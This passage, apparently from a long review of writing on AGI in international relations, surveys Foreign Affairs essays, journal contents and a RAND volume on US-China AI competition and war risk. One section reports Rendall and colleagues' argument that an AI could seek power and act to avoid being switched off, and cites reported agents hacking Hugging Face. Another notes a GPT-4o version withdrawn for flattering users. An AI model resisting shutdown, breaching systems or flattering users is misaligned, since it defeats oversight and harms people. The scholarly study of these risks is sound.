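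They suggest that officials choose the world they think most likely as a "base case", test each policy against it, and hedge against the worst of the others. They give no odds. If the three answers were independent, a planner would have to be about 80 percent sure of each for the base case to be more likely than not, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51. At 70 percent each, the chance would be about one in three. Few people who have followed the debate could honestly claim even 70 percent confidence on all three questions, so the hedging should matter more than the choice of base case.

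The answers are not independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, in which case World Two would become World One soon after Beijing found out. American policy can also change the answers, for instance when export controls make catching up harder.

*The Myth of the AI Race*, which Foreign Affairs published the same month, helps with the question about copying. In it, Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. If China trails by only months with a seventh as much computing power as the United States, catching up has been fairly easy so far. It could become harder once AI systems do most of the research, because a country's progress would then depend on how many of those systems it could run.

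Some of the earlier writers disagree on all three questions. Horowitz and Kahn describe something close to World Eight, with gradual progress, Chinese companies keeping pace, and a government in Beijing that cares most about adoption. Aschenbrenner's argument belongs in World One, provided that the laboratories can stop China from stealing their algorithms. Because of these differences, the two sides could argue about export controls for years without reaching agreement.

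Sullivan and Feldman say little about what the United States can afford. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, addressed this question in an October 2026 essay on "AI empires", which the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) published in translation three days later. They argue that a great power can usually manage only two of three things: a technological lead, strategic commitments around the world, and generous welfare at home. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest on its debt, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defense. An emergency program for World One would have to compete with both for funding. The introduction to the Chinese version objected to calling China an empire, but recommended the essay as a guide to what Western countries might do next.

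### What the essayists could leave out

Like Sullivan and Feldman, RAND's Pavel and colleagues produced eight futures. The RAND researchers described their method, so a reader can see roughly where their futures came from, while Sullivan and Feldman do not say how they chose their three questions or which earlier work they drew on. But Sullivan and Feldman's table is easier to use because it sorts futures mostly by conditions that a government has to deal with. The RAND futures are sorted partly by who gains, which is the outcome a government is trying to influence. Sullivan and Feldman's essay is too short for International Security, but it also gives advice for every case.

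The lack of footnotes matters more when an argument depends on numbers. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that the computing power used to train the leading models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, and that the latest models used five billion times as much as those of ten years before. Aschenbrenner later put the long-run trend at about threefold a year, or roughly 60,000-fold over a decade. The two estimates may compare different models, but *The AI Power Paradox* gives no source, so readers cannot check. Horowitz and Kahn report that "by some estimates" more than 80 percent of AI projects fail to deliver results, and that according to "industry surveys" 88 percent of pilot projects never reach production. They do not identify the estimates or the surveys.

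Some contributors are more open about their sources and interests within the same format. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins 2025) calls for closer cooperation between the government and AI companies, an argument that doesn't depend on AGI. It cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses, and discloses in the next sentence that Buchanan advises Anthropic. Readers still have to search for the analysis, but they know who produced it and why Buchanan might be inclined to believe it.

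*Foreign Affairs* published more than one side of the argument about AGI. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now* described AGI as the equivalent of "millions of brilliant minds" and reported that a growing number of experts thought it might soon make scientific discoveries. The essay concluded that the United States had "no time to spare" in drawing up a strategy. The magazine later published Horowitz and Kahn's case against this view.

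The range of opinion was also narrower because even the contributors who took AGI seriously were cautious about what to do. Sullivan and Feldman discuss a Manhattan Project for one of the eight possible worlds they describe, and Kahl and Mitre treat AGI as one of five races. Neither pair tells the government to stake everything on reaching superintelligence first, as Aschenbrenner did, or to plan on sabotaging its rivals. The editors may have rejected essays that made such recommendations, or may not have received any. The magazine also published some contributors more than once. Kahl followed *The Real AI Race* with *The Myth of the AI Race* six months later, and on 1 December 2026 RealClearPolitics' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) listed a new Foreign Affairs essay by Mitre about America's struggle to turn its breakthroughs into a real lead.

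## What refereed international relations journals have published since 2023

A web search in December 2026 found no article whose argument depends on AGI in any of twelve refereed journals of international relations and security. The search used the terms "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and "transformative AI" and covered 2023 onward. It did not search the full text of the journals' archives, and it covered some journals much better than others, so it may have missed individual articles. It is less likely to have missed a long exchange like the one over MAIM, because later writers would have cited it.

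| Journal | Query naming the journal | Contents lists checked |
|---|---|---|
| International Security | Yes | All five issues from Summer 2025 to Summer 2026 |
| Texas National Security Review | Yes | Summer 2025 |
| Review of International Studies | Yes | None |
| Security Studies | Yes | None |
| Journal of Strategic Studies | Yes | None |
| European Journal of International Security | Yes | None |
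| Journal of Global Security Studies | Yes | None |
| International Affairs | No | Parts of January, March and May 2026 |
| International Organization | No | None |
| International Studies Quarterly | No | None |
| European Journal of International Relations | No | None |
| Contemporary Security Policy | No | None |

The result is strongest for International Security, whose contents lists for the five issues from Summer 2025 to Summer 2026 have 25 entries. Two of the titles mention artificial intelligence, and none mentions AGI or superintelligence. The search provides only weak evidence about the last four journals in the table. Someone with library access could fill many of the gaps in a few days. *Current Journal Content* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, reprints contents pages from Security Studies and the Journal of Strategic Studies, and another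 issue of the bulletin covers three 2025 issues of International Organization. But titles can mislead, since an article on "emerging technology" might discuss AGI at length.

### Articles that need AGI

One way to sort articles is by how much their arguments depend on AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues would have no reason to recommend sabotage without the prospect of superintelligence. The argument of an article on autonomous weapons hardly depends on AGI if the subject comes up only in a closing paragraph, and Lamberth and Scharre's argument about arms control doesn't depend on it at all.

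The best example of a refereed article whose argument depends on AGI comes from the Journal of Cyber Policy, which is not one of the twelve journals. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) appeared there in December with the subtitle "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Horowitz and Kahn had made a related complaint in Foreign Affairs three months earlier. The article shows that a refereed policy journal will publish on AGI, at least when the author rejects the idea. Skeptics may have an easier time with referees because they do not have to defend a forecast.

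Among the twelve journals, the European Journal of International Relations came close to the subject in January 2026 with Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*. Rendall asks how a technology that threatens human existence gets adopted and then becomes so entrenched that nobody can give it up. He argues that relying on nuclear weapons leads to catastrophe in the long run, but that states keep them partly because of a belief that they make war less frequent. Much of this could apply to AI, but Rendall studies the atomic bomb, and his argument does not depend on AGI.

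Scholars have also posted articles online that look written for these journals. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states to start a war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. They set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely in general and then apply them to AGI. International Security articles often have this structure, with a theory first and a case after it. *High vs. Low AGI*, another 2025 preprint, classifies kinds of AGI using the old IR distinction between "high politics", meaning war and survival, and the "low politics" of trade and welfare. It also draws on securitization theory, which is about how an issue comes to be treated as a threat that justifies emergency measures.

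### General-purpose AI and machines in command

Passing mentions of AGI are the hardest to find by this method because they seldom appear in a title or abstract, so the search can't be used to count them. It did find articles whose subject falls between narrow AI and AGI.

Sticher's *War and peace in the age of AI*, in the British Journal of Politics and International Relations, starts from the shift from "predefined narrow applications" to general-purpose models. She thinks the dispute over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from a subtler transformation that has already begun. She expects AI to leave decision-makers better informed, despite the attention to disinformation. If she is right, this matters for the AGI debate, because many of the dangers come from governments misjudging each other. But it would not help much with what governments most need to know, which is how far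 a rival's secret project has got.

In the Journal of Strategic Studies in 2024, Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argued that AI will not be able to take over command in war. A commander has to infer the best explanation from scraps of evidence about a situation that may be unprecedented, whereas machine learning generalizes from past data. They do not think more data or computing power will close the gap. They focus on the machine learning that armed forces are buying now, but they argue for a limit in principle, which conflicts with Aschenbrenner's forecast that more computing power will keep removing such limits. Models have since become much better at reasoning through unfamiliar problems, which counts against a strict version of the claim. War is still a harder test than mathematics, because nobody can check the answer in time to correct it.

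In *AI and the future of IR*, published in the Review of International Studies, Erskine considers how people's perceptions of intelligent machines, including their autonomy and moral status, will affect world politics over the next fifty years. She distinguishes the moral agency of humans from that of institutions, such as states, and from the "synthetic" agency of machines. Her categories would obviously apply to an AGI that made its own decisions, but her questions also matter for much simpler systems, as when a government blames a targeting program for a strike that its officers approved.

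### What the journals published on narrow AI

Both of *International Security*'s articles on AI appeared in the Winter 2026 issue. *Deception and Detection* (2026) argues that AI strengthens cyber defense more than cyber offense. If so, Mitre's cyber "wonder weapon" is less likely, and so is the panic that fear of it might cause. In 2026, Rohozinski and Spirito also asked in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), whether AI can protect sufficiently against its own use as a weapon.

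The other article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, is about using AI to foresee attacks. The summary on the Belfer Center's *International Security* page lists obstacles that nearly all involve data, which may be hard to collect, corrupted, classified, off limits by law, or faked by an enemy's AI. A more capable system would still face most of these obstacles. An AGI might be better at noticing missing information, but it could not read a plan that existed only in a foreign leader's head.

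The Summer 2026 issue contains an article on whether emerging technology will expose missile submarines, and what that would mean for mutual assured destruction. Pruet and colleagues had assumed rapid progress in undersea sensing. Writers on AGI strategy tend to build on assumed answers to such questions, whether about submarines or cyber defenses. Journal articles address them one at a time, leaving AGI out. This is slower, and findings about the technology of 2026 may not hold once an AI system can redesign the sensors. But anyone who claims that superintelligence would disarm a nuclear power needs to know how hard submarines are to find without it.

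The Summer 2025 issue of the Texas National Security Review, *Rethink, Reframe, Re-examine*, has an article by Herbert Lin on the costs and benefits of using AI with nuclear weapons. The library of BIISS, a research institute in Bangladesh, lists two articles on AI from International Affairs. James Johnson's, from January 2026, is about whether AI can behave ethically in a military crisis, and Christian Schultheiss's, from May, is about satellites, AI and the sharing of information about shipping. In the Review of International Studies, Martini's *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security* examines how United Nations officials imagine the future of terrorism and counterterrorism.

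The fullest collective statement is *AI IR* (Baele, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024), a forum of short contributions on one theme. International Studies Review, a sister journal of International Studies Quarterly, published it in May 2024. Its seven contributors wanted to draw together a literature they found "thriving yet still fragmented". They cover autonomous lethal systems, synthetic images and text, and other intelligent systems that are already changing how states and groups interact, violently or otherwise. They all believe researchers should identify the specific places where AI has an effect and assess each one, and they are wary of talk of an "AI revolution" in world politics.

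That rule is sensible for studying a technology in use, but it leaves little room for AGI. Until somebody builds AGI, its only effects come from people expecting it. Researchers could study those expectations now, for example by interviewing officials in Washington and Beijing about what they believe the other side is building, and the results would fit the forum's approach well.

One of the seven was Kenneth Payne, who had been writing about AI and strategy since well before ChatGPT. His section compares human and machine strategists. A later paper cites it and his 2018 article in Survival for the point that AI relies on recognizing patterns and so does badly at tasks requiring empathy or a sense of context. In the Cuban missile crisis, an AI told to assume that everyone is rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

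Bode's review of the field, *تكنولوجيات الذكاء الاصطناعي وحقل العلاقات الدولية* ("AI technologies and the field of international relations"), gives a similar picture of its interests. She finds that IR scholarship on AI goes back further than one might expect and centers on the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. She also names three newer themes: how to conceive of technology, how to get beyond the idea of an arms race, and which actors matter. Neither list includes AGI, though it could come up under several of these themes. Erskine and Miller's (2026) introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, *Computer says, "war"*, also concentrates on existing technologies.

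### Three dangers of a race

The plainest claim that IR scholars have neglected AGI comes from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October paper by an IR scholar and two co-authors who have published on AGI in philosophy journals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that the discipline has begun to study AI and war but has focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI. They give no count, but Bode's themes and the contents of *International Security* are consistent with their claim.

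They start from forecasts rather than stipulating AGI as Stokes does. In one 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They then describe the risks of a race between the United States and China, which at most one side can win and the United States might not.

The race could also cause a war, an argument Rendall and colleagues base on established IR theory. In a 1995 article in International Organization, James Fearon explained that rational governments can go to war because each has private information about its own strength, so both may expect to do well. AI would make this worse because nobody can count it as they count missiles, tests of its capabilities are imprecise, and one side may not know that the other has already broken into its networks. States have also started preventive wars when they feared that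 a rival was about to overtake them.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons both to doubt and to fear that such a war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see no reason to attack anyone over it, and a state would need a strong reason to attack a nuclear power over its AI development. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

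The last danger they discuss, and the one they think IR has missed, is that people lose control of the AI. In realist theory, states want power because it helps them survive, whatever else they want. Several AI researchers make the same argument about machines, because having resources and being impossible to switch off would help an AI reach almost any goal. People who suspected an AI of seeking power would want to shut it down early, and an AI that expected them to try would have reason to act first. This would be a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions threaten the other, between people and a machine. As evidence that models already break rules they understand, the paper cites August 2026 reports by OpenAI and METR on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

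The paper has a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who wanted an American lead partly so that the United States could slow down and make its systems safe. His plan works only if the government in charge wants to use its lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues find little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States.

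Their main proposal is to do more research on controlling AI and to share the results, including with China. No government gains if its rival's AI escapes. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The comparison is inexact because a lock did not make a Soviet warhead more powerful, while a method that gets an AI to do reliably what its owner wants also makes it a better product and a better weapon. Human feedback, which laboratories used to make early chatbots less harmful, also did much to make them useful. Some safety research, such as tests for whether a model is deceiving its operators, is closer to a lock, and sharing it would help a rival less.

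No journal's name appears on the paper, and a search for its title in December 2026 found no journal version. This means very little so soon after October, because the paper cites newspaper reports from mid-September and even a quick journal could hardly have reviewed and published it by now.

### Where their sources on AGI appeared

The paper's 119 footnotes allow a small test of where writing on AGI appears. They include full references to 22 different works whose titles contain "AGI", "ASI" (artificial superintelligence), "artificial general intelligence", "transformative AI" or some form of "superintelligence".

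| Venue | Works |
|---|---|
| Preprints, blogs, forums and company websites | 7 |
| Refereed journals in philosophy, economics and ethics | 5 |
| RAND and other research institutes | 3 |
| Books and book chapters | 3 |
| Magazines and news outlets | 2 |
| Periodicals with optional or unclear peer review | 2 |
| Refereed IR journals | 0 |

The count was done by hand and could be off by one or two. It also depends heavily on the rule, which includes a news story with "superintelligence" in its headline but excludes *Situational Awareness*. Two more works with qualifying titles appear in the notes only in shortened form, with no venue. The count also covers only one bibliography. Rendall and colleagues naturally cited work they knew, and three of the twenty-two works are by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum or both.

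A second count from the same notes avoids the problem of titles by including every article from a refereed IR or security journal, whatever its subject. There are five. Fearon's is from 1995, Ayoub and Payne's in the Journal of Strategic Studies is from 2016, and Horowitz's in the Texas National Security Review is from 2018. The other two are Payne's section of the *AI IR* forum and Rendall's article on the bomb. So even authors looking for IR scholarship to build on cited only two pieces published in its refereed journals since ChatGPT, and neither depends on AGI. A broader definition of the field would include Global Policy, which published an article by Bostrom on openness in AI development in 2017.

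The journals had not always ignored the subject. Ayoub and Payne published an article on it in 2016, which Rendall and colleagues cite to support their argument that people and machines each have a reason to strike first.

The five articles in philosophy, economics and ethics are the most surprising part of the table. Philosophical Studies published one on whether aligning AGI makes it easier to misuse, and Analysis published one on whether a superintelligence would necessarily be moral. The notes also cite Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, which the interdisciplinary journal AI & Society published in 2026. The title rule excludes it from the table. All these journals use referees, so peer review itself cannot be what keeps AGI out of IR journals. Philosophers are used to assuming that something exists and asking what follows, and a philosophy referee will judge the reasoning,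 whereas a referee at a security journal is more likely to ask for evidence from actual cases.

### Military journals, Survival and an edited book

Contributors to professional military journals have been less hesitant. They include officers, defense officials and academics, who write mostly for readers in the armed forces, and the journals' review practices vary. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, expects AI to exceed human cognition within a decade and then cause an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought. He proposes a new philosophy of war called "techno-eschatology", after the branch of theology that deals with the end of the world. Less than three months earlier, Lindsay had used "eschatology" to mock the same expectation. "Immediate and total" is a very strong claim, because armed forces usually take years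 to absorb even minor new equipment, such as a radio.

Ford and Wiener's *Thinking about Strategy in an Artificial Superintelligence Arms Race* also belongs here because superintelligence is essential to its subject. Ford, a State Department official in the first Trump administration, publishes in Defense & Strategic Studies Online, a journal with close ties to the policy world.

Small Wars Journal, an online outlet widely read by soldiers, published at least two pieces that base their arguments on AGI. *The Code War* (2026) treats science fiction as a warning about the rivalry between the United States and China and argues for cooperation instead of competition. The other piece says that the effects of superintelligence are "beyond any present ability to model". Its next sentence predicts that, if such systems remain aligned, an advanced AGI and a superintelligence will probably fight a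 war in practically the same way. These two statements contradict each other, which two referees would probably have noticed.

Survival and The Washington Quarterly are harder to classify. Both publish articles by IR scholars, with notes, but Survival, as Lynn-Jones observed, has no academic peer review. Including Survival changes the history somewhat, because it published Payne's article on AI and strategy in 2018. It matters less to the question about AGI, because the one 2026 issue checked has no article with AGI in its title. The search did not cover the contents of The Washington Quarterly.

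The strongest borderline case is *Geopolitics of AI*, a 2026 book from Johns Hopkins University Press edited by the historian Hal Brands. In his chapter, "The AGI Moment", Paul Scharre recommends strategies for an uncertain future. Rendall and colleagues cite Scharre among the skeptics who point out that a brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production. They also cite Jim Baker's chapter for the possibility that AGI would help countries make commitments they could not later break, which could make both cooperation and coercion easier.

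University presses normally send manuscripts to outside readers, so Scharre's chapter probably had more scrutiny than a Foreign Affairs essay. But those readers judge a whole book and seldom have reason to reject it over one speculative chapter. Book editors can also ask someone to write a chapter on AGI, while journal editors mostly have to wait for someone to submit an article.

### What an empty search can mean

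If the search is right and these journals published no article that depends on AGI, their tables of contents don't show why. The journals may have rejected such articles, may still be reviewing them, or may never have received any.

Security Studies accepts about 11 percent of submissions. If it judged three manuscripts about AGI like any others, the chance that it would reject all three would be 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89, or about 70 percent. The chance of rejecting all would be 31 percent with ten manuscripts and 10 percent with twenty. The absence of AGI papers from a single journal is therefore weak evidence of bias unless many people have submitted them.

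The absence of such papers from several journals is more informative than their absence from one. If the seven journals named in the search had each decided on ten such manuscripts, and each accepted 11 percent, the chance that all seventy would be rejected is about 1 in 3,500. The true chance would be higher because the same manuscript often goes from one journal to the next, so the seventy decisions would not be independent. Even so, it is probably the case that few manuscripts were submitted, that they did worse than average, or that many are still awaiting a decision.

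An outsider can tell little about why a particular paper has not appeared in a journal. The working paper by Burdette and Demelash, for example, has a theory and an important question, but Rendall and colleagues were still citing it as a working paper more than a year after RAND issued it. A journal may have rejected it, or it may be in a second round of revisions, which would be normal after that much time. Burdette and Demelash may also never have submitted it because they had already reached the readers they wanted through RAND. The contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues had a simpler reason not to submit their papers to a journal, because they wrote them on commission.

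International Security published two articles with AI in the title in one issue, which is some evidence that editors do not reject all such work. It does not show how the same editors would react to articles about AGI, because referees might doubt the premise before reaching the argument.

Better evidence would have to come from the journals or the authors. Editors could report how many manuscripts on AGI they received each year and how many they sent to referees, without identifying anyone. According to the Belfer Center's *International Security* (2026) page, the journal publishes an editorial report on submissions, acceptance rates and decision times, but it covers 2013 to 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so even a breakdown by subject would end before most authors could have finished an article about it.

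## International relations scholars writing on AGI outside their journals

Several established IR scholars have written about AGI in short invited papers. RAND and Perry World House commissioned a volume on the AGI race in 2025, and Perry World House published a set of essays after a conference that autumn. Some of the contributors had published in the discipline's leading refereed journals.

### The September 2025 volume

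The volume by Kreps and colleagues is about how competition for AGI, mainly between the United States and China, might affect the risk of war. Sarah Kreps, James Fearon, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are political scientists who study war, deterrence or arms control. Karl Mueller works at RAND, and Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Michael Horowitz, one of the five editors, published his case against chasing AGI in Foreign Affairs the same month.

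| Contributor | When AGI might arrive | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | A long period when nobody knows how close rivals are |
| Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | Haste and corner-cutting |
| Fearon | Argument doesn't depend on the date | Terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and mass propaganda |
| Mueller | Not before the 2030s | What leaders believe about a rival's progress |
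| Vaynman and Volpe | Early to mid-2030s | Military AI that looks just like civilian AI |

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She builds on Robert Jervis's 1978 account of the security dilemma, which is worst when governments can't tell whether a rival's weapons are for defense. Between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, they had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles, because progress lies in code, data and private computing clusters. Kreps concludes that a faster race might be safer, since it would shorten the uncertain period.

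She also expects AGI itself to make crises less dangerous. It could estimate how sanctions would hurt the country imposing them, or how a rival would interpret a blockade. If both governments used similar simulations, they would have similar expectations about where a move would lead. Governments and companies would build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them and present the results, so neither government would have to hand over its system.

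This argument depends on speed, but more on openness. Kreps assumes that governments can see their rivals' test results and know roughly how much computing power those rivals use. She admits that a country might suffer if it shared this information and its rival did not, and that China might prefer secrecy. The editors ask whether competition would make openness less likely, which seems probable.

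Another difficulty comes from Fearon's 1995 article on the causes of war. He argued that private information can lead to war, and more openness would help with that. But he also argued that a declining state may attack because it can't trust a rising rival to keep its promises later. Better information doesn't solve this problem and might make it worse. A government that knew its rival would have AGI in six months would have a clearer reason to attack than one that was only guessing.

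Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because companies and governments that fear coming second have a reason to skimp on safety. He gives evidence that companies already do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks. Brundage argues that if companies had simply become better at testing, they would also have fixed more of the known faults before release, yet OpenAI had recently had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users.

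His evidence is more concrete than Kreps's, but it is about companies, and he applies it to governments too. He fears that haste could lead to a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a clash before anyone can intervene, much as trading programs caused a sudden stock market crash in 2010. He also fears it could lead to an attack on a rival's AI program, a terrorist attack planned with AI, or a loss of human control.

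Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. If it is 15 to 30 years away, governments face decades of suspicion, and moving faster might help by shortening that uncertain period. If it arrives by the end of 2027, little of that period is left to shorten, and there is hardly any time to arrange the openness Kreps wants. Brundage also predicted that AI would be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025. That was too early, but progress since then fits his timetable better than hers.

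### Why Fearon doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence

Fearon challenges the belief behind both *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* that the first country with AGI or superintelligence might dominate the others. He starts with nuclear weapons, which let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The size of a nuclear-armed country therefore matters much less than a country's size did before 1945. North Korea's population is 7 percent of that of the United States and 2 percent of China's, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion.

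Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weak country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. The United States couldn't safely invade China even if AGI gave it a vastly larger economy. Fearon sees no need to panic or adopt very costly or dangerous policies to avoid coming second.

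AGI could change this only by letting a country destroy nearly all of its enemy's warheads before launch, or stop nearly all of them afterward. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would need thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. If it had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, and these chances were independent, it would have about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

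The defender can also make the problem harder. Fearon draws on a book by RAND's Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors well enough to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, especially if the defender uses decoys. A country worried about its submarines could move them to a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies couldn't follow. A country with a near-perfect missile defense would tempt its enemies to smuggle in small bombs in advance, as traffickers do with drugs.

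The 37 percent figure would not apply to a cyberattack that disabled the enemy's whole command system, because all the warheads would then fail together. Fearon proposes isolating the system from outside networks and using strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He adds that the effects of such an attack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. These precautions are sensible but take time. Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken nuclear forces as countries deploy them now, and that the rush to repair them could be dangerous. Aschenbrenner's argument concerns the period before those repairs are finished. If superintelligence made ten years of military progress in one, a defender that needed five years to rebuild its forces would be vulnerable.

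Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, since by assumption people cannot yet conceive of it. He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder. If writers can credit AGI with any power that physics allows, they can always invent a threat that no defense can meet. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict which way a general's coin would land or whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories, and armed forces willing to reorganize around it.

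Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They are right, and people can sometimes take precautions against a danger they don't understand. Medieval ports isolated ships from places with plague centuries before anyone knew what caused it. But quarantine did less harm than a war would. A president considering an attack on Chinese data centers would need some idea of the odds, which can't be inferred from how hard superintelligence is to imagine.

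The reply also does not refute Fearon's main argument, which is about whether one country could disarm another. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own goals, the main worry of Rendall and colleagues. The two positions are compatible. If coming second is tolerable, as Fearon thinks, and racing makes a loss of control more likely, as Rendall and colleagues think, the United States has even less reason to race.

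Fearon expects AGI to do more harm through individuals and small groups. If everyone could make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, at least one of the world's 8 billion people would. He thinks the United States and China could cooperate against this, as the superpowers did against the spread of nuclear weapons. But biology has so many peaceful uses that dangerous work would be hard to detect. He also doubts that AI propaganda could persuade a whole population of the same thing, so he expects it to leave people more divided and less willing to trust anyone.

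### Mueller on preventing an attack

Mueller asks how a country ahead in AI could stop a frightened rival from attacking its laboratories, data centers or researchers. He sorts the options into three approaches.

| Approach | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Hide, harden or duplicate facilities; destroy the means of attack first | Expensive in advance, and the attacker can choose the weakest point |
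| Threaten and respond | Promise to retaliate | The rival may doubt the threat or expect to attack undetected |
| Reassure and reward | Share technology; be open about intentions | Suspicion fades slowly, and governments can break promises |

Better defenses may not deter an attack that costs almost nothing. Suppose a cyberattack costs $1 million, carries no risk of retaliation, and has a 5 percent chance of delaying a rival's project. It is worth trying if the delay is worth more than $20 million, which is very little compared with the cost of a large data center. The defender therefore also has to make attacks riskier or more expensive for the attacker, for instance by getting better at identifying who was responsible.

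The approaches can also conflict. A country can't make its data centers as safe as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. Mueller therefore favors measures with few of these side effects, including spare capacity, better tracing of attacks, and talks with China. Hardly any of these measures would make China feel less safe. The Rideout strategy that he and Frelinger proposed seven months later relies on the same kind of resilience.

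Mueller also advises Washington not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, because a rival might believe it. This advice is difficult to follow because, as he points out, the government has much less influence over how people see AGI than companies do, and companies have strong reasons to promise investors a revolution. He acknowledges that Beijing may not want to attack, and might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, copy it, and try to make better use of it.

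### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe began with their own refereed work, a 2023 article in International Organization that compared the major weapons technologies of the last 150 years. They argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. They call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's tanks or its other industries, but those checking how a country uses AI might need to see its algorithms, training data and plans, which would reveal a great deal about its economy and armed forces.

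They would therefore stop trying to limit AI itself and try to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Governments have made such distinctions before, often by accident. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Military AI might carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or use separate networks.

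A small group of leading countries and AI companies would agree on these standards and impose stricter terms on outsiders, which is why Vaynman and Volpe call it a cartel. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict sales to countries outside it. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing customers. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

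A watermark can identify a military AI system, but anyone cheating could leave it off, so an unmarked system isn't necessarily civilian. Vaynman and Volpe suggest audits, but auditors looking for unmarked systems would need much of the access that the two scholars expect governments to refuse. A clear line between military and civilian AI also helps little if the danger is AGI itself, because a company could build AGI to sell to businesses and its government could take it over soon afterwards.

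Vaynman and Volpe say their proposed cartel can work only if the first country to build AGI does not gain a massive advantage and nobody can keep a secret lead for long. Under those conditions, AGI would be much less frightening even without a cartel. The cartel is therefore more useful for controlling AI-enabled weapons than for stopping a race to AGI.

The editors write that the contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, but the contributors disagree about inspections. Brundage wants inspections modeled partly on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and large data centers are hard to hide. Vaynman and Volpe call such an agency for AI "fundamentally flawed", and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. Both have a point, because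 inspectors could probably count most of the world's best chips but could not learn from the count what the chips were being used for.

### Weisiger and Dumbacher

Perry World House (2025) held a conference on AI and international politics on 6 and 7 October 2025, with AGI as one of four topics. Henry and Shattuck's (2025) report on the conference, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, came out alongside short essays by invited authors. Some of these essays, such as Werbach's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), were about subjects other than AGI.

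Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that he is not equipped to say how likely AGI is. He assumes it will arrive, as Stokes later did for CNAS, and asks how much it would help an army.

Weisiger expects intelligence to help less than people suppose, because a capable enemy makes itself unpredictable. If an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two targets and the defender can guard only one, even the cleverest defender will guard the wrong one half the time. When Germany defeated France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but French and British generals might have realized in time and cut off the German army in the Ardennes. Weisiger says an AGI could pick the best gamble, but the gamble could still fail.

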